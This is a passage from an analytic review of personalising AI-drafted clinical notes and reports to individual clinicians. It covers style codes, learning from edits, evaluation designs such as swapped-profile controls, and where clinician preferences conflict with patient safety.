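Separating style from content may be more useful than any of these scores. A hospital could fix the style in one guideline and leave the list of topics to the clinician. A clinician who thinks a contingency plan would only frighten a particular patient could then delete that heading before the model writes anything, and the model wouldn't need to learn the clinician's views beforehand. Koraş and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians would find this quicker than editing a finished draft.

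## Fitting a model to one clinician

A hospital's archive contains the writing of many doctors, but a single clinician has written far less, and a newly hired one may have nothing on file. Developers can still try to learn an individual's writing by labelling each author in a shared model, putting the author's texts in the prompt, describing the author's habits in words, or collecting the author's edits to earlier drafts. They can also let clinicians choose a style from a menu instead of learning it from their writing.

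### A code for each physician

Tie, Shin and colleagues (2023) used the first method in *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*. PET scans show how actively tissues take up a tracer, and doctors use them mostly for cancer. The findings for a whole-body scan are often 250–500 words long, so physicians can differ a lot in what they include in the impression.

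The team collected 37,370 reports by 65 physicians at one institution and trained models to write the impression from the findings. Each input included a code for the physician who dictated the report, and during training each model learned to associate the code with that physician's style. Changing the code then changes the style of the impression, while the rest of the model is the same for all physicians.

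In one published example, a patient has lung cancer and a small nodule on the adrenal gland. The model produced four points with measurements when given the code of a physician who writes in detail, and three short points when given a terser colleague's code. The first output included a recommendation for a dedicated CT or MRI of the adrenal nodule, while the second stated that the nodule could be followed on future surveillance scans. The code changed the medical advice as well as the style because the model learned both from the same reports.

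Three nuclear medicine physicians then reviewed 24 cases each, half of them their own, without being told who had dictated the originals. They scored each impression from 1 to 5 based on how much of it they would have to change.

| Impression | Average score |
|---|---|
| The physician's own | 4.75 |
| The model's, in the physician's style | 4.08 |
| A colleague's | 4.03 |

The model's and colleagues' impressions scored about the same but had different faults. Colleagues' impressions fell furthest below the physicians' own on clarity and organisation (2.50 against 2.92 out of 3), while the model's fell furthest below on factual correctness (2.58 against 2.97) and recommendations (2.69 against 3.00). Most of the remaining faults in the model's personalised impressions were therefore medical, and a more accurate shared model would help reduce them.

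The gap between 4.75 and 4.03 is some of the better evidence for stable differences between clinicians. The physicians wanted to change very little in text they had dictated earlier, and noticeably more in text their colleagues had dictated. However, they may have recognised their own phrasing, and the colleagues' impressions were about different patients.

The scores don't show that the code helped, because no physician saw the same case drafted with someone else's code. The closest comparison is with colleagues' cases, which the model drafted in the colleague's style. The physicians found 32 of 36 drafts acceptable in their own style and 28 of 36 in a colleague's. The difference is in the expected direction, but chance could easily produce a gap of four drafts.

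A physician who joins after the model is trained has no code. Tie and colleagues tested a similar situation by using the codes of three of their own physicians on 100 reports by 62 outside physicians. ROUGE-L fell by 29%. They attribute the fall to differences in style, but the outside reports all came from a lymphoma trial, so the patients differed too.

Developers could enrol a newcomer without retraining the model by trying every existing code on a few of the newcomer's old reports and keeping the best match. This takes little compute, but it gives the newcomer the style of the most similar colleague. With 65 codes and only a few reports, the best match would also depend partly on luck.

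### Examples and descriptions

Putting a clinician's own texts in the prompt avoids the enrolment problem. *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports* describes a 2023 method by Yan and colleagues. One model extracts the clinical content as a list of findings and their relations. A general language model then uses the list to write a report, imitating the style of a few reports by the target radiologist. Human judges could not distinguish the results from real reports in over 75% of cases, but the usual automatic scores did not improve.

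The judges' verdict shows that the text looked natural. It doesn't show that the particular radiologist would have liked it.

The automatic scores are no better as a test of personalisation, because greater likeness to a clinician's past notes is weak evidence of a better note. In the PET study, ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of 0.398 with one physician's quality scores, compared with 0.654 between two physicians' scores. A model can also raise its ROUGE score by repeating a physician's stock sentences about normal organs, without getting better at choosing what belongs in the impression.

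*Decoding Clinician Authorial Style*, a 2026 preprint on clinical summaries, suggests that ROUGE may not detect an individual's style. ROUGE and BERTScore largely failed to distinguish pairs of texts by the same author from pairs by different authors. The researchers also used a language model to extract features of each author's writing, such as its rhythm, its narration and the structure of its sentences and lists. These features worked better, identifying the author with up to 73% accuracy.

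How impressive the result is depends on the number of authors, since guessing would be right half the time with two and a tenth of the time with ten. Authors may also be recognisable by their patients or their templates. But if the result holds up, some of the habits a personalised model needs to learn do recur from one patient to the next.

The researchers used the extracted features to generate new summaries, which clinicians compared blindly with the original notes. Clinicians chose GPT-4's drafts less often than the originals, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's about as often, and in some cases more often. Since the result changed with the model, clinicians' preferences may depend more on the model than on the style features. Comparing drafts by the same model with and without the features would test this.

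### Learning from edits

Clinicians already edit AI drafts, so edits are the data for personalising a model that take the least extra effort to collect, but they are messy. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 visits for which a commercial ambient scribe (a program that drafts a note from a recording of the visit) had written the assessment and plan. It classified edits by whether they changed clinical content, whether the model's input supported them, and whether they were *global* (useful to clinicians in general) or *personal*.

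Clinicians often add facts that the model could not have known, such as something they noticed but didn't say aloud. An automatic tagger flagged such edits in 57% of notes, and a manual check of 20 notes confirmed 80% of the flags, so the team estimates that over 45% of notes contain at least one. Because the check was so small, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 32%, which is still a lot, or as high as 54%.

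A model trained to reproduce these additions learns to make things up. In the team's test on hospital discharge summaries with simulated edits, training on the raw edits cut one model's accuracy score from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. Removing the unsupported edits before training largely prevented this drop.

Separating global from personal edits was harder. Three nurse practitioners from a pool of ten labelled each of 25 edits, and all three agreed on 16. The automatic tagger matched the experts' majority label on 13, which is about chance. This isn't surprising, because whether a preference is personal depends on what other clinicians do. If only one doctor always changes "hypertension" to "HTN", the edit is personal, but if everyone does, the shared model should write "HTN". Nobody can tell which from a single edit, but a developer with thousands of edits could count how often each clinician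 makes each kind.

Jeong and colleagues treated personal edits as noise and left personalisation for later work. Removing these edits reduced the gain in similarity to clinicians' own summaries for two of their three models, so some edits tagged as personal were probably useful to everyone.

Other studies of ambient scribes suggest that many edits follow a common pattern. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians mainly compressed and reorganised the drafts, removing both technical and lay terms. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, an interview study, clinicians described rewriting text to fit their specialty's norms, and those facing more billing and legal scrutiny reported more of this work. A version of the model for each specialty would handle much of this rewriting.

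The study of language shifts found one group of clinicians who barely edited and another who edited heavily, and it links the difference to personal style and tolerance for risk. It also mentions time pressure and familiarity with the software, which are not preferences a model should learn.

### Settings for length and format

Asking clinicians what they want is much simpler than inferring it. Suki, which makes an ambient scribe, lets each clinician choose concise, balanced or detailed notes. For the history of the present illness, the assessment and the plan, the clinician can also choose paragraphs or bullet points. The software saves these choices and applies them to all of the clinician's later notes. A new doctor can use the settings on the first day, see what each one does and change it.

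Suki says that matching a clinician's preferences reduces editing, but its documentation gives no measurements. A length setting may help, because half of the reasons clinicians gave for their ratings in the CT study by Phadke and colleagues concerned the level of detail. Clarity and prioritisation made up 24%, and recommendations or clinical inference 12%. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* also recommends simple controls over length, as long as they don't remove clinically important context.

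But the settings are crude. They are set per clinician rather than per visit, so a doctor who wants two lines for a sore throat and a page for a new cancer has to keep changing them. They also can't express a rule such as "keep it short, but always list the drugs the patient has stopped". A clinician could write such rules into a prompt, as a personal version of the authoring guidelines that Koraş and colleagues used, and reuse it for hundreds of notes.

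In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a small pilot in palliative care, resident physicians judged the AI note after each visit for accuracy, organisation and usefulness, then revised the prompt to suit their own preferences. Reactions were mixed, both on time saved and on whether the notes improved. The pilot had no comparison group, so even a clear improvement could have come from the residents getting used to the software.

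### Testing without a universal target

If clinicians want different text, no single reference or average rating can show whether personalisation works, so each clinician has to provide the standard for their own drafts. An easy first check is to hold back some of a clinician's texts from training and see whether the personalised model predicts them better than a shared model does. This tests whether the model has learned anything about the clinician, but it has the same weaknesses as any comparison with past notes.

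The clinician should then choose between drafts for the same patient without knowing how the developer made them. The original radiologists in the study by Phadke and colleagues did this, but we can't tell from their votes whether they preferred a draft because it suited them individually or because it was better in general.

A *swapped-profile control* can. Each clinician also rates drafts that the model wrote for a colleague, based on the same findings. Suppose clinicians A and B at two hospitals give these average scores:

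| | Draft in A's style | Draft in B's style |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1, clinician A | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Hospital 1, clinician B | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Hospital 2, clinician A | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Hospital 2, clinician B | 3.4 | 4.0 |

At both hospitals, A prefers the draft in A's own style by 0.6 points. A study that tested only A would call personalisation a success in both places. At Hospital 1, however, B prefers A's style too, so everyone there should get A's style. The benefit of matching the draft to the person is

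fit = ½ × [(S_AA − S_AB) + (S_BB − S_BA)]

where S_AB is A's score for a draft in B's style. The fit is zero at Hospital 1 and 0.6 at Hospital 2. A clinician who marks everything harshly doesn't affect the result, because the formula compares each clinician's scores only with one another. A style that everyone likes better doesn't affect it either.

The two clinicians should come from the same specialty, since swapping a surgeon's profile with a paediatrician's would mostly measure the difference between specialties. They should rate some drafts again after a few weeks, to check that their preferences last. The test also needs a good shared draft as a third option. If both clinicians at Hospital 2 gave the shared draft 4.5, it would be the better choice even though each personalised draft suited the clinician it was written for.

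None of this shows whether personalisation saves work. To show that, a trial would have to assign personalised and standard drafts at random and measure how much editing each needs. Two randomised trials of ambient scribes compared scribes with usual care, which can show whether a scribe helps but not whether personalising its drafts reduces editing. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to usual care. In *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025), 25 clinicians used a scribe with a standardised template and 20 worked as usual.

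Randomising visits rather than clinicians would be best, so that each clinician receives both kinds of draft. Physicians differ greatly in how much they edit, and some have little to gain. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in the 960 notes with data, and left 15% of those notes unchanged.

Suppose a physician changes 20% of the words on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between notes. Researchers would need about 140 notes of each kind, perhaps a few weeks' work in a busy clinic, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%. They would also have to count the errors left in the signed notes, because clinicians might check a draft less carefully when it sounds like their own writing.

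### Matching an automatic judge to a person

Developers would like a language model to do some of this rating. *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) compared GPT-4 with four medical experts on 246 pairs of AI-written summaries of health questions, medical answers and online consultations. Each judge could prefer either summary or call a tie. GPT-4 agreed with individual experts on 36.65% to 50.54% of pairs, compared with about 33% expected from random choices.

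The experts didn't agree much with one another either. All four gave the same verdict on only 19.2% of pairs. On average, each expert agreed with the majority of the other three 45% of the time, and GPT-4 scored 47% on the same test. By that measure GPT-4 was as good a judge as another expert, so it was also a poor substitute for any particular one.

Chen and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4 agreed with at least one expert on 83% of pairs. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because with four experts and only three possible verdicts, most verdicts have at least one supporter. Given how often the experts agreed, a judge choosing at random would match at least one of them on roughly 60% to 76% of pairs.

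They suggest that prompts could adapt a judge to a particular user or institution, but they didn't test this. A developer could show the judge some of one expert's verdicts and check its predictions on new pairs. The check could again include a swap, where a judge fitted to expert 3 should predict expert 3 better than it predicts expert 4. The range from 37% to 51% doesn't guarantee that this would work. An expert who rarely calls a tie will often disagree with a judge that frequently does, even if they favour the same summaries. An inconsistent expert would be hard for any judge to predict.

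An automatic judge that hasn't been matched to the clinician may judge more like a lay reader than an expert. On the three simpler sets of summaries, GPT-4 agreed with two people without medical training 64% of the time and with the experts' majority verdict 51% of the time. When GPT-4 and the lay readers disagreed with the experts, they often preferred fluent text or surface detail, while the experts put clinical accuracy first. Using this judge to tune a clinician's drafts could therefore make them more pleasant to read but less useful to the clinician.

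### The costs of a personal model

The PET model learned from an average of about 480 reports per physician, and the custom model in the CT study learned from years of each radiologist's work. Residents, temporary staff and new arrivals have much less past work to learn from, so a few examples in a prompt or a menu of settings may be the only practical option for them.

A large archive includes habits that the clinician has since dropped. A radiologist who adopted a new guideline last month has years of reports that follow the old one. Giving more weight to recent reports helps, but leaves fewer examples to learn from. Once the clinician starts signing AI drafts, the new reports consist partly of the model's own writing. If the developer retrains on them, the model may learn phrases that the clinician tolerated but did not prefer.

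Personal profiles also raise privacy concerns for patients and staff. Example reports contain patients' details, and data ownership was one reason Tie and colleagues did not test GPT-4. A profile detailed enough to imitate a clinician may also identify the author of an anonymous note. A manager could use edit histories to see who signs drafts unchanged. Clinicians who expect this might make pointless edits, which would spoil the data for personalisation.

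Someone also has to check every version, because a profile can copy a clinician's errors and, as with the adrenal nodule, change the advice. If all 65 physicians in the PET study reviewed 24 cases each, as the three readers did, that would take 1,560 reviews, and the hospital would have to repeat at least some of them whenever it changed the underlying model. A menu of three lengths and two formats has six combinations, which would take 144 reviews at 24 cases each.

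## Differences that should not be personalised

A personal model that accurately learns a clinician's lasting preferences could still write drafts that are worse for patients. Some preferences are a poor guide to what is safe, and a model shouldn't learn them, however many clinicians share them.

### Preferred answers and safe answers

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably clinicians prefer safer answers in *Preferred, Not Safer*. Their data come from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians choose between two unlabelled AI answers to a clinical question and score each one. Over 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between 13 language models. They scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria that included harmlessness (no dangerous recommendations) and accuracy (correct facts, in line with current guidelines). A score of −1 or −2 counts as a failure.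 As on MedArena, clinicians mostly judged answers to questions, not drafts of notes or reports.

The table shows six of the 12 models with published results. The preference score comes from a Bradley–Terry model.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
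| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The most popular model had the highest rate of harmlessness failures. Across all 12 models, the correlation between preference score and harmlessness failures is about −0.06, so the ranking says almost nothing about which models fail. (Elhassan and colleagues print −0.61 on a chart, which doesn't follow from their published rates.)

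This is weaker evidence than it looks, because clinicians judged the models on different cases. GPT-4o and four other models also had to interpret images such as ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). On ECG questions, 86.9% of answers failed on accuracy, compared with 0.3% in endocrinology. Harder questions can raise a model's failure rate without lowering its preference score, because that score compares two answers to the same question. The two measures could therefore be unrelated even if clinicians always chose the safer answer.

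A better test is whether clinicians chose the answer that they themselves had scored as safer. For 5,168 comparisons with the necessary data, the published rates imply these results:

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When clinicians gave two answers different harmlessness scores, they chose the one they had scored as safer 93% of the time. That is much higher than the paper's title suggests, although clinicians may have given higher scores to whichever answer they already liked. Having a second clinician score the answers would remove that problem.

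The 42% of comparisons with equal harmlessness scores are more worrying, because something else must have decided many of those votes. Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict votes from different features, measuring fit on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The fit was 0.551 using only accuracy and harmlessness, 0.588 using only what they call surface features (length, clarity and completeness), and 0.731 using all the features, so the two groups overlap heavily. Calling completeness a surface feature is also odd in medicine, since an answer that leaves out a warning is incomplete. The data therefore suggest that polish affects votes, but they don't show that clinicians care more about polish than safety.

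A reward model trained on such votes may learn to reward length or clear layout from the pairs that are equally safe. It can then score a more dangerous answer higher because it is better presented. Pooling more votes doesn't help, because averaging doesn't remove a preference that most clinicians share. Personalisation doesn't help either, because a personal reward model learns from the same kind of vote. If a clinician is unusually fond of polished text, their personal model may well be less safe than the pooled one.

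The remedy in both cases is to collect safety scores separately from preferences. Elhassan and colleagues suggest reversing any vote for an answer that the clinician scored as more harmful or less accurate than the other. This would reverse at most about 6% of votes in the 5,168 comparisons.

### Where clinicians agree about safety

If safety is to be a minimum standard for every draft, clinicians have to agree on what that standard is. On MOOVE, they agreed moderately well about harmlessness. They agreed best about fairness, confidence and awareness of context, and less well about accuracy, following instructions and handling uncertainty. The low agreement on accuracy suggests that facts may not be the easiest part to agree on. Some of this disagreement may arise because guidelines differ between countries.

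In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked three clinicians to choose between pairs of AI answers. On questions about patient safety, the clinicians' average kappa was 0.43. On the quality of the reasoning behind triage decisions, they had low confidence in 95.9% of their verdicts, and the researchers couldn't calculate agreement. The clinicians were more confident about safety, but we can't tell from these results whether they also agreed more. The 0.43 is based on only 16 responses, all from cases where three AI judges had been unanimous and the clinicians were fairly confident, so agreement on ordinary cases is probably lower.

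In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Agreement was low despite a shared rubric, with intraclass correlations of only 0.09 to 0.30. It was worst on suicide and self-harm, where a shared minimum standard matters most. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different approaches, which the researchers label safety-first, engagement-centred and culturally informed.

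Some psychiatrists also scored consistently higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. This level noise matters a lot for a cut-off such as a floor, because a lenient psychiatrist will pass responses that a strict one fails.

Yet clinicians can agree about suicide risk when the questions are specific. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), they rated chatbots on criteria such as checking whether the user was in danger and guiding the user to human care, with an agreement coefficient of about 0.77. The two studies differ in other ways, so their coefficients may not be directly comparable. But it is surely easier to agree on whether a chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts than on how good its response was overall. A common minimum standard is most realistic when its requirements are this concrete.

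### Choices with no safe side

A more detailed rubric won't settle every disagreement. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 dilemmas in which each option is medically reasonable but serves different values. In one, the doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or let the patient leave. Twenty-five US physicians chose an option in every case. Pairs of physicians agreed in 38% to 82% of cases, and the kappa for the whole panel was 0.244. In 24 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the votes.

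Physicians in the study disagreed about which values were at stake as well as what to do. Pairs of physicians agreed 59.0% of the time on whether an option promoted, violated or didn't affect a given value, such as respect for the patient's wishes.

These results show why a single preference target is a bad fit for such dilemmas, but not how common the dilemmas are, because the researchers selected contested cases. Language models usually gave the same recommendation every time, even where physicians were split. Four of the 12 models also gave the patient's wishes only 6% to 13% of the total weight, while the physician panel gave them 44%.

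Matching each physician's values is not a good solution either. Even with 50 decisions per physician, the researchers could distinguish the priorities of only 11 of the 25 physicians from an equal weighting of the four values. More importantly, the patient's values should count in these decisions. A model that silently adopted the physician's values would make it less likely that anyone asked the patient about theirs.

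### A layered target

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes three tiers of limits for chatbots in general, none of which can override a tier above it. The law rules out some content for everyone, each organisation adds its own restrictions, and users can personalise whatever remains, such as reading level and style.

Clinical drafts need a slightly different division, because many disagreements concern choices that are neither forbidden nor matters of taste.

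| Part of the draft | Who decides | How to evaluate it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, omissions and harm | One standard for everyone | Specific criteria, marked by clinicians other than the user |
| Contested medical choices | The clinician, with the patient where possible | Whether the draft shows the options |
| Format and length | The user | The user's own choices and editing load |

The middle row is the hardest to build. Models can describe both sides of a dilemma. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, their explanations covered 86% of the relevant values on average, with the two options weighted equally. But a developer can't find contested choices by asking a model the same question repeatedly and looking for inconsistent answers, because variation in a model's answers had almost no correlation with physician disagreement (−0.005 on average). Developers would need verdicts from several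 clinicians, or a list of choices known to be contested. They would also have to limit how many options a doctor must confirm per note, since a doctor who has to confirm ten will soon stop reading them.

### Three drafts

One doctor may write the plan in a visit note as bullet points where another would write a paragraph. If both versions contain the same drugs, doses and follow-up, the choice is stylistic and the user can make it, unless the department has an agreed note format. The only danger is that shortening sentences into bullets removes a reason. "Stop ibuprofen" is less useful to the next doctor than "stop ibuprofen because of kidney function", so that difference belongs in the top row.

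The second draft is the impression from a CT scan for a suspected blood clot in the lung. The scan shows no clot, but the impression leaves out an 8 mm nodule recorded in the findings. A radiologist who likes short impressions might well choose this draft over a longer one. The doctor who ordered the scan may read only the impression, and then nobody arranges a follow-up. An abnormality that needs follow-up should be in the impression, whatever style the radiologist prefers.

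Whether a report should mention a 3 mm nodule in a young non-smoker is less clear, and radiologists often disagree about omissions. A hospital could set a threshold for reporting nodules, based on size and risk. The threshold would be a medical judgement, and some radiologists would disagree with it, but doctors reading a report that mentions no nodule would know that the radiologist found none that met the threshold.

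A reply to a patient with stomach pain might suggest fluids and an appointment but not say when to seek urgent help. One clinician might delete that warning to keep the message short, another because it could frighten the patient, and another by accident. The edit is identical in each case, so a model trained on the edits can't distinguish a stylistic preference from a medical judgement or a mistake. A "concise" setting could also remove the warning without anyone having decided that the patient didn't need it.

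This draft shows that format and length can't be a completely separate layer from content. Cutting a reply to 40 words requires a medical judgement about what matters least. One solution is to fix the required content first and shorten only the wording. "Go to the emergency department if the pain becomes severe or you vomit blood" takes 14 words. A sentence like this should be compulsory for symptoms that could become an emergency. For milder problems, the draft could include it as an optional line, and the clinician could decide whether that patient needs it.

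Instructions about manner can also change the medical content. Abdullahi and colleagues asked models to triage patients while acting as a "bold" or "cautious" emergency physician. One model sent slightly more patients to emergency care when told to be cautious (72% against 69%), but another sent slightly fewer (85% against 87%). The differences are small, but their direction is unpredictable. Telling a model only that it was an emergency physician or nurse had larger effects, improving accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points on emergency cases but often reducing it by about 10 points on primary care cases. A profile that works in one department may therefore be unsafe in another.

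### Fitting too closely to one person

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured a possible harm of personalisation. They took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and trained it further on a single user's choices. Its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%, but only with two sets of simulated users, who never contradicted themselves. The users in one set were designed to have opposite tastes.

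The scores stayed about the same with real people, who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. There was also little to personalise, because the majority verdict already matched each person's choices 81% to 87% of the time. None of the data were clinical, and the models are very old. The study is a good reason to retest safety after personalisation, but it is poor evidence of how much safety a hospital would lose.

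A model may also strengthen a clinician's habits. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, warn that feedback loops can make users behave more and more like their past selves. Training can have a similar effect even without a loop. Suppose a clinician forgets the warning about urgent help in 70% of replies, and their choices between drafts follow the same pattern. By Halpern and colleagues' formula, with β at 5, a model that was initially equally likely to include or omit the warning would omit it 99% of the time after training.

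Personal styles may also make records harder for colleagues to use. A patient in hospital for a week may have notes by six doctors, and a nurse looking for the current plan at night would have to search six layouts. Software could reduce this problem by storing the content once and displaying it in each reader's preferred format, but it couldn't restore anything the writer's profile had left out.

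Defenders of personalisation can reply that clinicians' notes already differ in style, and that colleagues cope with this and hospitals accept it. They can add that the clinician reviews every draft and remains responsible for it, so a personal model only saves typing. This is a good argument for leaving sentence length and layout to the user. It also means that personalised drafts should be compared with clinicians' current notes, including their omissions, rather than with perfect ones.

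The argument for personalisation is weaker for errors, because review works best when the clinician and the model tend to miss different things. Suppose a shared model omits something important from 5% of drafts, and the clinician overlooks a fifth of those omissions. Then 1% of the signed texts have a serious gap. If a personal model makes as many omissions but learned them from that clinician, the clinician may overlook nearly all of them, leaving a serious gap in almost 5% of the signed texts. Clinicians also let through advice they disagree with, as the Indian eye surgeon did with the advice on hair washing.

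These percentages are invented, but a hospital could measure the real ones. It could delete an important finding or warning from some drafts written in the clinician's own style and some in a standard style, then count how many omissions the clinician notices in each style before signing. Researchers would have to restore the missing text before any draft reached a patient. If clinicians caught fewer omissions in drafts written in their own style, even a profile that changed only style would pose a safety risk.
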